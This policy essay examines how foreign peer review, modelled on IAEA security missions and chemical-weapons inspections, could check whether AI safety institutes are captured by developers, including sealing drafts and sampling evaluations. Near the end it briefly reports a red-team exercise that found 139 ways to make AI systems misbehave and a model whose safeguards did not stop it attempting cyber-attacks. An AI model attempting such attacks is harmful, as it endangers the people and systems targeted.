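The host usually receives the final report about two months after the mission, according to the IAEA's 2023 brochure *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. By September 2023 the agency had completed 100 IPPAS missions in 60 countries. The 112th took place in Pakistan from 28 September to 9 October 2026, according to Daily Excelsior's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime*. That is about four missions a year since 2023. Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2016) estimated in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* that it would take about 20 reviews a year to regularly cover every country with a nuclear programme and some countries that have only strong radioactive sources. IPPAS is well established, but most countries go many years without a visit.

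### Missions to Britain and the United States

Both governments whose AI institutes are at issue have hosted IPPAS teams. In 2011 a team visited Sellafield, the large nuclear site in north-west England, and the port of Barrow, through which nuclear material travels. It was the first mission anywhere to review computer security. Another team came in February 2016 to check what Britain had done about the advice. Robin Grimes, then chief scientific adviser at the Foreign Office, said the missions had let Britain draw on foreign expertise and identified good practice it could share, according to Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA missions seek to improve nuclear security*.

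The United States hosted its first mission in 2013 and its second from 26 February to 8 March 2024 (IAEA, 2024). The Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, hosted the second. Nuclear Engineering International described an 11-day visit by nine people. A Canadian led the team, which also included an IAEA official and experts from Argentina, Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland, Switzerland and Britain. They reviewed the national rules and visited a reactor that scientists use for benchmark experiments and safety training at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

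The American mission is useful evidence because the Energy Department also belongs to CAISI's taskforce on national security tests. The department keeps some of the most closely guarded secrets in the world, but it let an Argentine and a Pole inspect part of its work by choosing which part to open. The team reviewed a reactor at Sandia, far removed from weapons design, and examined how the Americans protect nuclear material, not what they build with it. CAISI could similarly open its dealings with developers to review while keeping the details of its cyber-attack tests closed.

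France and Pakistan have also hosted missions, so at least four states with nuclear weapons have accepted this kind of visit. Official secrecy alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse all foreign review.

### Who reads the report

The IAEA gives one copy of the report to the host country and keeps the other. It classes the report as highly confidential, lets its own staff read it only if they need to, and shares no part of it with anyone else without the host government's express permission.

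This resembles originator control, except that the host controls a document that others wrote. An IPPAS team accepts this condition before starting work, which avoids a dispute like the one over the Europol audit, but there may be no public report.

The public gets a press release. In 2016 Nilsson and colleagues complained that these releases usually gave the dates and the team leader's name but none of the findings. More recent releases include a verdict. The teams that visited the United States in 2024 and Pakistan in 2026 both found a "robust" nuclear security regime, and the 2015 mission to Canada used the same word. These verdicts may all be correct, but they are too general to show whether Pakistan guards its plutonium as well as Canada does.

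A bland press release can also mislead people when nobody can check it against the report. The team in Pakistan visited only one facility, a civilian power station near Karachi that closed in 2021 and is being dismantled. The Indian news site Rediff headlined its story *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026). "Clean chit" is Indian English for a clean bill of health, but the team inspected no weapons, and the article does not mention such an inspection. If reviewers made a similarly narrow visit to AISI and issued a polite press release, a minister might tell Parliament that international experts had found the institute independent.

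The IAEA shares some of what its teams learn. With the host's permission, it adds good practices to a database, which has more than 500 entries and is open only to government-designated contacts, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). The agency made 100 of these practices public in its 2023 brochure, after removing sensitive details about particular countries. One operator, for instance, gave its employees packs of playing cards with a security or safety tip on each card. The agency has not published a matching list of recommendations, so outsiders can read about unnamed countries' good practices but not their weaknesses.

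Nilsson and colleagues wanted the agency to share all types of findings without naming the country or the site. They also argued that, with few exceptions, information about a country's overall system, such as its laws and procedures, is not confidential. In their view, the information that needs protection is mostly detail about particular facilities.

### The countries that published

By 2016, the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had each published the IPPAS mission results that concerned their national systems. The Dutch government has continued to do so, and in March 2024 it published Rijksoverheid's *Summary 2023 IPPAS-mission in The Netherlands* (2024).

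The Canadian case is the best documented. In October 2015, ten experts spent two weeks reviewing Canada's nuclear security under all five modules, visiting a power station, a used-fuel storage site, a company that processes nuclear substances and a university reactor. Afterward, the IAEA announced that Canada was "undertaking strong and sustainable nuclear security activities" and that the team had made recommendations and suggestions, but it did not describe them.

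Staff at Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2016), then proposed releasing the full report "with minor redaction of sensitive information". The regulator posted it on 8 April 2016, a little over five months after the mission ended. In the report, the team made three recommendations and 30 suggestions and identified 21 good practices. Two of the recommendations concerned computer security. The third concerned a review of the regulator's own resources, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report*.

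Of these published findings, the recommendation on resources comes closest to evidence about an institution's independence. A regulator without enough people or money may have to rely on what companies tell it, which is one of the milder routes to capture. The recommendation could be very informative to a member of parliament voting on the budget and would be of little use to a thief. Under the normal IPPAS rules, it would have been kept confidential, as would the guards' response times.

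The regulator's only explanation for the gaps in the published text was that it had removed portions "to protect sensitive information". An outsider cannot check whether all the missing passages would have helped an attacker or some were just unflattering. The remaining text is modestly reassuring because it includes a recommendation about the regulator's own resources, which a regulator that wanted to hide criticism would have had a reason to black out.

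In *International Atomic Energy Agency mission concludes that Canada has a mature* (2016), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission also thanked Canada's nuclear companies for their cooperation in making it possible to post the report. An AI institute that wanted to publish a review would likewise need developers to cooperate wherever the text contained their trade secrets. AISI would have less leverage than the Commission, because developers can stop sending it models, while nuclear companies need the Commission's licence to operate.

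### Safety reviews of the same regulator

The IAEA also reviews nuclear safety, which concerns accidents rather than attacks. Its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) sends foreign experts to check a country's safety regulator against IAEA standards, which require the regulator to be independent of the companies it regulates. An IRRS mission is therefore more relevant to developer capture than an IPPAS mission is. Governments commonly publish the IRRS report.

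Canada hosted an IRRS mission in 2019, led by the head of Slovakia's nuclear regulator. World Nuclear News' *IAEA team reviews Canadian regulatory system* includes some of the recommendations, along with praise for the regulator's openness about its decisions. The final report became public on 18 February 2020, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission posted a link to it next to Canada's response. The commission treats reports on individual power stations similarly. In *Working internationally to improve nuclear safety and security*, it invites readers to read the IAEA's safety report on Bruce Power, which runs a large power station in Ontario.

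The same agency reviewed the same regulator twice within four years. Canada chose to publish both reports, and each came out within months. Publishing the safety report was ordinary, but Canada described itself as one of the first countries to release this kind of security report, and it removed passages before doing so.

Part of this difference is justified. Publishing a safety flaw, such as a weak flood wall, puts pressure on the operator to fix it and rarely makes an accident more likely. Publishing a security flaw, such as a weak fence, creates the same pressure, but a thief can also read the report and may attack sooner as a result.

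That reason applies only to facts an attacker could use. The draft of the IAEA's revised guide, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), defines sensitive information as information whose unauthorised disclosure, alteration or loss could compromise nuclear security. It excludes information that is valuable only for an organisation's operations or finances. Some cases are borderline. A shortage of inspectors is an administrative problem, but a smuggler who learned of it would know that checks were unlikely. The draft also warns that people can sometimes work out a secret by combining several harmless facts. Still, it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a regulator lets companies edit its conclusions.

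Much of a review of AISI's independence would resemble a safety review, because it would examine AISI's legal powers, its budget, its dealings with the companies and how it reaches its findings. If the two sides called the visit a security review, officials could cite a respectable precedent for keeping the whole report confidential. That would be harder to justify if they modelled the visit on IRRS and kept a closed annex for anything that could help someone attack a computer network or make a weapon.

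### What a team may be unable to judge

The IAEA acknowledges the main limit of IPPAS in its guidelines, where it warns that a team "may not have either the time or access to the necessary sensitive information" to judge whether a site's protection works. Its two examples of such information are the design basis threat (the official description of the attackers a site must be able to resist) and how long barriers would delay intruders and guards would take to respond.

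If the fences and doors at a site delay thieves for ten minutes and armed guards arrive in eight, the protection works. If the delay is only six minutes, the thieves get inside before the guards arrive. A review team that doesn't know these times can find out whether the operator measures the delay, runs exercises and repairs what fails, but not whether the protection would work.

Under the guidelines, a team reviewing how a country assesses threats does not need to know the threats in detail, as long as it can establish that officials assess them through a systematic process. Nilsson and colleagues, however, write that a team reviewing a facility does assess the effectiveness of its protection as a whole. Both descriptions may be true of different missions, since much depends on what the host decides to show. A reader of the press release cannot tell which kind of mission took place.

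How much this limit matters for a review of an AI institute depends on what the reviewers want to know. To judge whether AISI's biological tests would catch a dangerous model, they need to see the tests, which may be the most secret thing AISI has. But most of the information they need to check whether a company influenced the result would remain after the dangerous details were removed.

But a review that looks only at procedures could miss capture completely. For example, AISI might have an excellent rule that testers must log every comment from a developer and give a technical reason for every change they make in response. A review team could find the log complete even though the testers, knowing what annoys the company, had learned to write mild first drafts. The company would then rarely need to object, and the findings would be too soft even though the testers had followed the rule.

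To catch this, the team would have to compare the raw results with the first draft in several cases. IPPAS teams do something roughly similar when they visit sites to see whether people follow the national rules in practice. At AISI, the team could examine a handful of completed evaluations instead of sites. Where the raw results are secret, the team would need some form of managed access, in which the host hides agreed details but must still let the reviewers answer their question.

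### What would carry over to an AI institute

Most of the IPPAS procedure for handling secrets would transfer fairly easily to AI institutes. AISI could agree a scope with a foreign team, approve its members, have them sign confidentiality undertakings, show them sensitive files in its own offices and check the draft for secrets. To share unclassified files, it would need the consent of any company whose trade secrets they contained, but no new treaty. CAISI could do the same with its unclassified evaluations. An IPPAS-style agreement would not override the American rules on classified files, so it would help little with reviewing the NSA's part of a test.

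The IAEA would be harder to replace. It picks the team, keeps the second copy of the report and can compare one country with another. No international body plays that role for AI institutes. The obvious substitute is a team from other institutes in their international network, but many of those would depend on the same few companies for access to models. A reviewer may hesitate to criticise AISI for being too gentle with OpenAI if her own institute hopes to receive OpenAI's next model. Academics and auditors from other fields would be freer to criticise, though fewer of them would know how to read an AI evaluation.

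An IPPAS team can also measure a host against a convention on protecting nuclear material, its amendment, and detailed guidance, all agreed by governments. The team can point to the provision that the host has failed to meet. Governments have agreed no comparable text on how an AI institute should deal with developers, so AISI could dismiss an unwelcome finding as the reviewers' opinion. The host and the team could partly solve this by writing down a few standards before the visit, for instance that a developer may correct facts but may not ask for a change of emphasis.

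The biggest difference is what the host wants from the review. A government that invites an IPPAS team would suffer if thieves stole its plutonium, so it has a strong reason to act on bad news even if nobody else reads it. For example, the head of Finland's nuclear regulator, Petteri Tiippana, said in the IAEA's 2023 brochure that his country was using the findings of its 2022 mission to renew its Nuclear Energy Act. He also named the chance to exchange information in confidence as one of the main benefits of a mission. In nuclear security, a confidential report can achieve most of its purpose because its readers want the problem fixed.

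IPPAS rules would be a weak check on developer capture, especially where capture is worst. A report on capture may go to the person it criticises. A director who had allowed companies to shape the institute's findings could keep the report secret and ignore its recommendations, since hosts decide whether to carry them out. The reviewers could not warn Parliament or the press without breaking their undertakings. A follow-up team could ask what had changed, but only if the institute invited it.

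Confidential reviews would still have some value. A new director who suspected a problem might want an honest outside opinion before confronting her staff or the companies. A minister might want evidence for a law that gives AISI a right of access to models. Testers might also speak more freely in private. An employee who softened a finding two years ago is more likely to admit it to a foreign reviewer if she doesn't expect it to appear in a newspaper. Reviewers could protect her in a public report by leaving out her name and the model's.

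The Canadian example suggests a workable compromise in which everything stays confidential during the visit and the report is published afterwards with the dangerous passages removed. For this to be a real check, the institute would have to promise publication before the team arrived, since it could otherwise withhold an unfavorable report. The terms could set a deadline and limit removals to security details and trade secrets. They could also let the team state in the report whether the missing passages affected its conclusions, which would make it riskier to remove something just because it was embarrassing.

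In the imaginary review of AISI, one finding changed from "substantial" to "limited" help after the developer objected. If nobody at AISI could give a technical reason for the change, the published report could state that in one sentence. Even if AISI removed the description of the attack and the names of the model and developer, readers would still learn that a company's objection had changed a finding without a reason on record.

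## Checking a claim without seeing the secret

An IPPAS host decides which sensitive papers its visitors see and need not offer a substitute for those it withholds. Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention give inspectors a stronger position through managed access, under which the host may still hide its secrets but must give inspectors another way to answer their question. Both also allow for the possibility that the host is cheating, which makes them a better model for investigating developer capture than a visit by friendly advisers.

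### What a host may cover, and what it owes in return

According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or undeclared, in another member state. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors, none of whom may come from the accusing or the accused country.

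The detailed rules are in an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The host and the inspectors negotiate how much access the inspectors get to each place. The host may protect anything sensitive that is unrelated to chemical weapons. The annex lists methods for doing this, and most have a rough equivalent in an office that holds AI test reports.

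| What the host of a chemical inspection may do | What AISI could do in a review |
|---|---|
| Take sensitive papers out of offices | Take intelligence reports out of a file before the team opens it |
| Put covers over equipment | Black out the instructions that made a model write attack code |
| Limit the analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals are present | Confirm only whether a figure in the report matches the test log |
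| Ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random | Ask reviewers to pick a set number of evaluations at random |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Let one reviewer read a passage and tell the others whether it matters |

In return, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach of the convention.

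Nuclear inspectors work under a similar rule. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and many states have signed an additional protocol that gives its inspectors wider access. Under this protocol, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets and knowledge useful for making weapons. That would suit AISI, whose files contain developers' trade secrets. However, the arrangements must still let inspectors do what they need to provide "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared nuclear activity, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016).

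The practical solutions are often ordinary. An IAEA guide (2014) describes a site where security staff accompanied the inspectors, helped them frame photographs to avoid sensitive objects, and then reviewed the pictures with them. Inspectors can read especially sensitive design documents on the state's premises and leave them there under an IAEA seal so that they can be examined again. This gives AISI a precedent for keeping disputed pages under seal in its own safe.

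### Who decides when they disagree

During a chemical inspection, the host makes the final decision on many details, such as how much of a cover to lift. If the two sides can't agree on the boundary of the inspected site within 72 hours, the host's boundary applies. But that boundary must include the whole area that the accusing state named, and the host must provide some access inside this area within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country.

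The OPCW's governing bodies, not its inspectors, assess compliance, and grave cases can go to the UN Security Council or General Assembly, according to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023). A host state that conceals too much from inspectors therefore risks an unfavourable judgement from other governments. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to know how well this pressure works.

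The standard nuclear safeguards agreement provides a formal procedure for disputes over extra access during special inspections, with a faster route for urgent cases. Foreign reviewers at AISI would have nobody to appeal to. They could only write in their report that AISI had not let them answer a question, and the terms of the visit should protect their right to do so. Otherwise a reader might take "we found no evidence of influence" to mean that the team had seen the files.

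### The bomb that was really a piece of cobalt

Britain and Norway began testing managed access together in 2007. They wanted to know whether a country without nuclear weapons could check that another country had dismantled one, without learning how to build one. The main exercise took place in Norway in June 2009, and *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes it in detail.

Britain and Norway swapped roles to avoid any risk of passing on real weapons knowledge. Norwegians played the hosts, from the nuclear-armed "Kingdom of Torland", and Britons played inspectors from the "Republic of Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to follow one through the process. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies treaty verification,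 observed the exercise.

The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, searched them with a metal detector, and, only in theory, had them change their clothes. They covered sensitive objects, including dismantlement tools, and marked areas that the inspectors could not enter. They supplied the equipment, took the measurements while the inspectors watched, and read every page of the numbered notepads before releasing it.

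The inspectors relied on a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where the object had been. They swept rooms for hidden radioactive material, then sealed the rooms and containers. They put a dab of glue mixed with glitter on each seal, which formed a random pattern that is very hard to copy. Later they compared photographs of the pattern to see whether anyone had swapped the seal. But some seals peeled off painted walls, the vehicles were almost impossible to seal, and a covered tool might have hidden a container for smuggling material out. The hosts also had trouble supervising the inspectors, who sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements on their own.

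The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the objects Torland had declared as the bomb and its containers had gone through the declared process. But they could not confirm that the declared bomb had been an Odin bomb. The documents they saw came from Torland, and their measurements could show only that the contents were consistent with its declaration. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. Reviewers of an AI institute would face it too, since they could follow a draft presented as the first through every later change and still not know whether an earlier one existed.

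In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a low-security building on a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. This was a preparatory visit rather than a dismantlement, and the planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012), the hosts refused to provide maps or describe how the bomb's container was built. They allowed four inspectors at a time into the storage building for at most 75 minutes. The inspectors thought this meant 75 minutes in the room with the container, but the hosts counted all time in the building, including the time spent putting on protective clothing, which took up a good part of the visit.

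The Norwegians met their formal objectives but had little confidence in what they had learned, and they could not tell how someone might have removed material unseen. The organisers attributed much of the difference from 2009 to the hosts' attitude. That is plausible, though the site, the task and the teams had also changed. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments recommended agreeing clear procedures and definitions in advance. They also suggested asking why each kind of information is classified, since a state might be able to share some of it safely. For example, it might reveal a building's security arrangements and then change them.

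Other trials had similar results. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants can lose confidence in the process. According to IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, participants in a multinational exercise thought that monitored dismantlement should be possible but that tough challenges remained. Such exercises are also labor-intensive. NuDiVe, held in 2022, took thousands of working hours, far more than six experts could put into a two-week visit to AISI.

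### A machine that answers yes or no

In the 2009 exercise the inspectors also used an information barrier, a device that examines secret data and releases only an agreed result. A detector measured the gamma radiation from a closed container, and an electronic unit compared the measurements with the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was absent or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the measurements. In 2012 the teams tested a later version on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. It checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds an agreed threshold without revealing the ratio.

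The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, for example through a hidden memory chip. The inspector must be sure that the green light isn't rigged to come on whatever is in the container. Each side therefore has reason to worry if the other builds the device.

Britain and Norway tried to solve this by designing the device together from ordinary commercial parts. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any component, and they could then take the original away to examine it. Afterwards they could check every module except the one that had processed the secret data, which is also where tampering would help a cheat most. In 2015 the UK-Norway Initiative still described its device as a research tool, and the problem of getting both sides to trust such equipment in real use remained unsolved.

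An information barrier for AISI's files could be a short computer program that reads the secret test log and the final report, then outputs whether the success rate is the same in both. The host would check that the program released nothing else, and the reviewers would check that it made the comparison.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if reviewers may ask enough questions. Twenty such answers can identify one possibility among 1,048,576 (2²⁰). AISI would therefore have to approve the whole list of questions together instead of judging each one separately. The hosts in Norway similarly learned that requests that were harmless individually could become sensitive in combination.

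### Outside tests on locked computers

Engineers have developed a more general version of this idea for AI. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner and can issue a signed statement of which program it ran. A developer could load its model into the enclave, and AISI could load its secret test questions, after both had inspected the program. Only the agreed scores would come out, so the developer would not see the questions and AISI would never hold a copy of the model.

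OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for studying data without copying it, has tested this arrangement with AISI and Anthropic. The trial appears to have used a small public model and public questions in place of secret ones. It therefore showed that the method can work technically, but not that a developer would trust it with its best model or a government with classified questions. OpenMined has also worked with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion to let outside researchers analyse recommendation data without receiving it. That is closer to what a foreign reviewer needs, because she wants to study the institute's files, not a model. Neither project examined an AI institute's dealings with developers.

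Reviewers could write a program that compares the test log with the final report for every evaluation AISI has completed and counts the cases where the figures differ. AISI's security staff would read the program, run it on their own secure computers and, if an official agreed it was safe, release a single number, perhaps 7 out of 100. The reviewers would not have seen any classified pages, and they could then ask AISI to explain the seven discrepancies.

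Automated checking works better for figures than for words. A program can easily detect that 9 successes in 20 attempts became 1 in 20, but it can't easily judge whether "limited" fairly describes what a model did. An AI model could compare the wording, but the best models for the job come from the companies whose influence the team is investigating.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, discuss "verifiable audits", whose results other people can confirm as accurate. They think research on verification methods suits cooperation between rival states better than joint model testing does, because it can often deal with claims whose content both sides already know. They also warn that a participant could hide a flaw in a shared tool and use it later to fake compliance. To guard against this, they suggest developing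 the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. A government could publish the checking program while keeping the information it checks secret.

### Sealing a record in advance

An enclave can prove that a program ran on a particular file, but not that the file is genuine. If AISI rewrote an embarrassing first draft the week before the reviewers came, the program would compare the wrong document. AISI could guard against this suspicion by making a cryptographic commitment to each draft when the tester finishes it.

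It would do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good modern method, nobody can in practice work out the file from its hash or find a different file with the same hash. The procedure would go as follows:

1. The tester finishes the first draft and, before the developer sees it, adds a long random number to the file.
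2. A computer calculates the hash of the file, including the random number.
3. AISI gives the hash, with the date and the evaluation's serial number, to someone outside the institute, such as a parliamentary committee, and keeps the file in its own safe.
4. Months later, a reviewer reads the file at AISI, calculates the hash again and compares it with the one that the committee holds.

If the hashes match, the draft has not changed since AISI sealed it. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the contents. Without it, if a file contained only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

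Classified passages complicate this because blacking out a paragraph changes the file's hash. AISI could solve the problem by giving every paragraph its own random number and hash, then depositing only an overall hash calculated from the list of paragraph hashes. To reveal paragraph 7, it would show the reviewer that paragraph, its random number and the hashes of all the others. She could then confirm that paragraph 7 belonged to the sealed draft without reading the rest. This would suit CAISI especially well because American officials already classify documents paragraph by paragraph.

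Sealing moves the initialisation problem to an earlier date but doesn't solve it. AISI could still soften a draft before sealing it. It could also seal a harsh version and a mild one and later open whichever was more convenient, unless the rules allowed only one first draft for each serial number. And it could leave an evaluation off the list, though reviewers could look for omissions by comparing the list with AISI's access agreements and computing bills. With sealing, a dishonest institute at least has to plan its deception before it knows which files a foreign team will ask for.

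### How many files to open

A team with two weeks can't read everything. It could review a sample of the sealed drafts, just as nuclear inspectors measure a sample of a stock of material.

Suppose AISI has sealed 100 evaluations, and in 10 of them it softened the conclusion after the developer commented. The reviewers choose 20 at random and compare the sealed first draft with the final report. They miss the problem only if all 10 softened evaluations are among the 80 they leave unopened. The chance that the first of the ten is there is 80 in 100. If it is, 79 of the remaining 99 places are unopened, so the chance for the next is 79 in 99, and so on down to 71 in 91. The chance of missing all ten is the product of these ten fractions:

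(80 × 79 × … × 71) ÷ (100 × 99 × … × 91) ≈ 0.095

The team therefore has about a 90% chance of finding at least one softened conclusion, which is a good result for one-fifth of the reading. This assumes that the checker recognises every softened conclusion she reads. The table shows the effect of changing this or another assumption.

| Sealed evaluations | Softened | Opened | How often the checker recognises a softened one | Chance of finding at least one |
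|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | Always | 90% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | Half the time | 66% |
| 100 | 3 | 20 | Always | 49% |
| 40 | 4 | 8 | Always | 61% |

The last row is closer to the number of evaluations that CAISI had announced by May 2026. Its shares are the same as in the first row, but the chance of success is much lower. The team would have to open 17 of the 40 to get back to about 90%.

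Recognising a softened conclusion is hard because some milder wordings are honest corrections. To tell the two apart, the checker needs to understand the test well and see the developer's comments and the tester's reasons. A foreign civil servant who is good at auditing but has never tested a model might do little better than the 50% in the second row.

The team must also choose at random from the whole list. If 30 of the 100 evaluations are classified and the team may choose only from the other 70, it will find nothing if all 10 softened conclusions are among the 30. Someone with the right clearance, such as a domestic auditor, could check any classified files drawn. If nobody does, the team can draw conclusions only about the unclassified files. AISI should not be allowed to swap a chosen file for another, since even one swap could hide a softened conclusion.

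Finding nothing in 20 files would be good evidence that AISI had not softened ten or more conclusions, but very weak evidence that it had never softened one, because the team would miss a single case four times out of five. That risk may be acceptable if the worry is a general habit of pleasing companies, but it isn't if the worry is one alarming result about one powerful model.

### Judgements that leave no trace

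All these methods check statements already made. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors could only confirm what Torland had declared. Bucknall and colleagues similarly distinguish confirming a claim about an AI system from discovering something new about it. AISI can declare that a file is the original draft or that a figure matches the log. It can also declare that it reached a conclusion independently, but that claim is about people's reasons, which no program or seal can check.

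A tester who has learned to write mild first drafts would therefore leave the same file as one who honestly thinks a model's help was "limited". Both would seal their drafts on time, their final reports would match those drafts, and both would pass a random check.

The same is true of decisions made before any draft. A manager may leave out a test because a company dislikes it, or because the test is poor, and may settle this by phone. Reviewers could ask a few outside experts to read the raw results and write their own conclusions without knowing which company made the model. If AISI's wording was regularly milder than the experts', the reviewers would have a reason to question the testers. They would still not know whether the testers had feared losing access or had simply disagreed with the experts.

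## Whether the secrecy is warranted, and whether it can hide developer influence

Some of what AISI and CAISI know would help an attacker. Testers coax dangerous behaviour out of a model to find out what it can do, and a full account of their methods is close to a set of instructions. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that a result can be useful even without the method, because it may point a competitor or a criminal towards research that had not looked promising. If AISI reported that a model was poor at designing a pathogen but good at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, a malicious reader would know which questions to ask it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of chemical, biological and nuclear abilities can also expose national security secrets that are not about AI.

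### The case for keeping results closed

The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each person who can open a file has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n readers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 6% for six readers and 45% for sixty. The 1% is invented, but the risk grows with the number of readers whatever the figure. That is a good reason to limit the number of readers, but a weaker reason to refuse a review. If sixty officials and contractors can already open the file, adding six reviewers raises the chance of a leak from about 45% to 48%, and probably by less if they read the file in AISI's offices and take no copy.

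Developers might also share less information with the institutes if they expected outsiders to read it. They provide most of this information voluntarily, and Thurnherr points out that an institute may not know what to ask for. The companies also have other testers available. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit or end, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación. The prediction that developers would share less is plausible, but it is an awkward defence against a charge of capture, because the more an institute has to hide to keep companies cooperative, the more power those companies have over it.

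A government may also want time to prepare before others learn what a new model can do. If the NSA discovers that a model can break into a common type of router, it can warn the manufacturer, or use the weakness itself, before anyone else knows. A columnist for Semafor described this head start as the real use of the unpublished American testing framework. The columnist doubted that officials were hiding much about whether models are safe, because they did not yet know much. But the head start ends once the manufacturer has repaired the router and the model is on sale, and the NSA then loses very little by opening the file to reviewers.

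These arguments justify hiding particular details from particular people, often for a limited time. They don't justify closing a whole institute to review.

### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, developed a framework for deciding which information the British and American institutes should share with the international network of institutes. She considers whether sharing would build trust, agreement or capacity among the members, then whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or aid misuse, and whether the information is sensitive or proprietary. She uses these criteria to sort each kind of information into one of three tiers.

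| Tier | Examples | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on how to run and expand an institute; standards for evaluations and for managing risk; testing software such as AISI's Inspect; definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Early research results; forecasts of what models will be able to do; detailed test methods; results of pre-release tests, once the model is out; results of tests done after release | Decide case by case |
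| "High Trust" | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results of pre-release tests, while the model is still unreleased; access to unreleased models; model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with particular allies |

In this scheme, a pre-release test result stays in the most restricted tier until the company releases the model, then moves to the middle tier. A foreign team that reviewed only completed evaluations of released models could therefore avoid much of the most restricted material.

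The table mostly omits the records that would show developers' influence, because Thurnherr was writing about research cooperation. The closest entry, an institute's norms and organisational structure, is in the lowest-risk tier. Her questions can still help assess a developer's comments on a draft. Disclosing a request to replace "substantial" with "limited" would not help an attacker, while a comment explaining how a safety filter works would be proprietary and might help someone get past the filter. An institute could show reviewers the wording request and black out the explanation.

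Thurnherr calls the framework provisional and says later research should split its categories more finely. The tiers rest on her judgement rather than on a record of leaks and the harm they did. She expects the balance to shift if governments gain the power to compel companies to share information, since the institutes would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

### What secrecy costs

American officials have long acknowledged that their government classifies too much. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the security rules encouraged overclassification. Its chairman, Thomas Kean, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. His figure was an impression, and it did not concern AI tests. But any official who can classify documents has an incentive to overclassify, because she may lose her job for releasing a real secret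 and will rarely be punished for classifying a harmless page. In 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required inspectors general to check how their departments used the power to classify.

The best recent evidence on AI is the refused request for the White House's testing framework. Officials cited classification for 29 of the 30 records, including 28 messages that companies had already received. A refusal this broad makes overclassification hard to dismiss, but it does not prove it, because nobody outside can read the records.

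Officials also withhold findings that they never classified. In October 2024, researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by exposing private data, as well as weaknesses in a government standard meant to help companies test their systems. NIST finished a report but did not publish it after the change of administration, reportedly because it might conflict with the new government's policies, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). Companies that relied on the standard therefore did not get the finished account of its flaws.

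When evaluations are secret, other governments lose information that many of them cannot produce themselves. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and NIST published the results on its website. A health ministry in Nairobi considering the model could have read them without employing any testers.

The halt to CAISI's assessments in June had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and AISI released a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyber-attacks. Because this finding was public, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, could quote it in an August letter to the commerce secretary and ask precisely what the department would do about it. He also demanded the specific justification for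 blocking CAISI's other reports.

The exception also weakens the claim that the halt protected dangerous knowledge, since the assessment covered cyber-attacks, the same subject as the new classified process. The exception could have an innocent explanation, because Kimi K3's developer had released the model for anyone to test and AISI had a say in the joint publication. Still, officials allowed an unflattering cyber result about a Chinese company while results about American companies stayed unpublished, which would suit the American companies whether or not anyone intended it.

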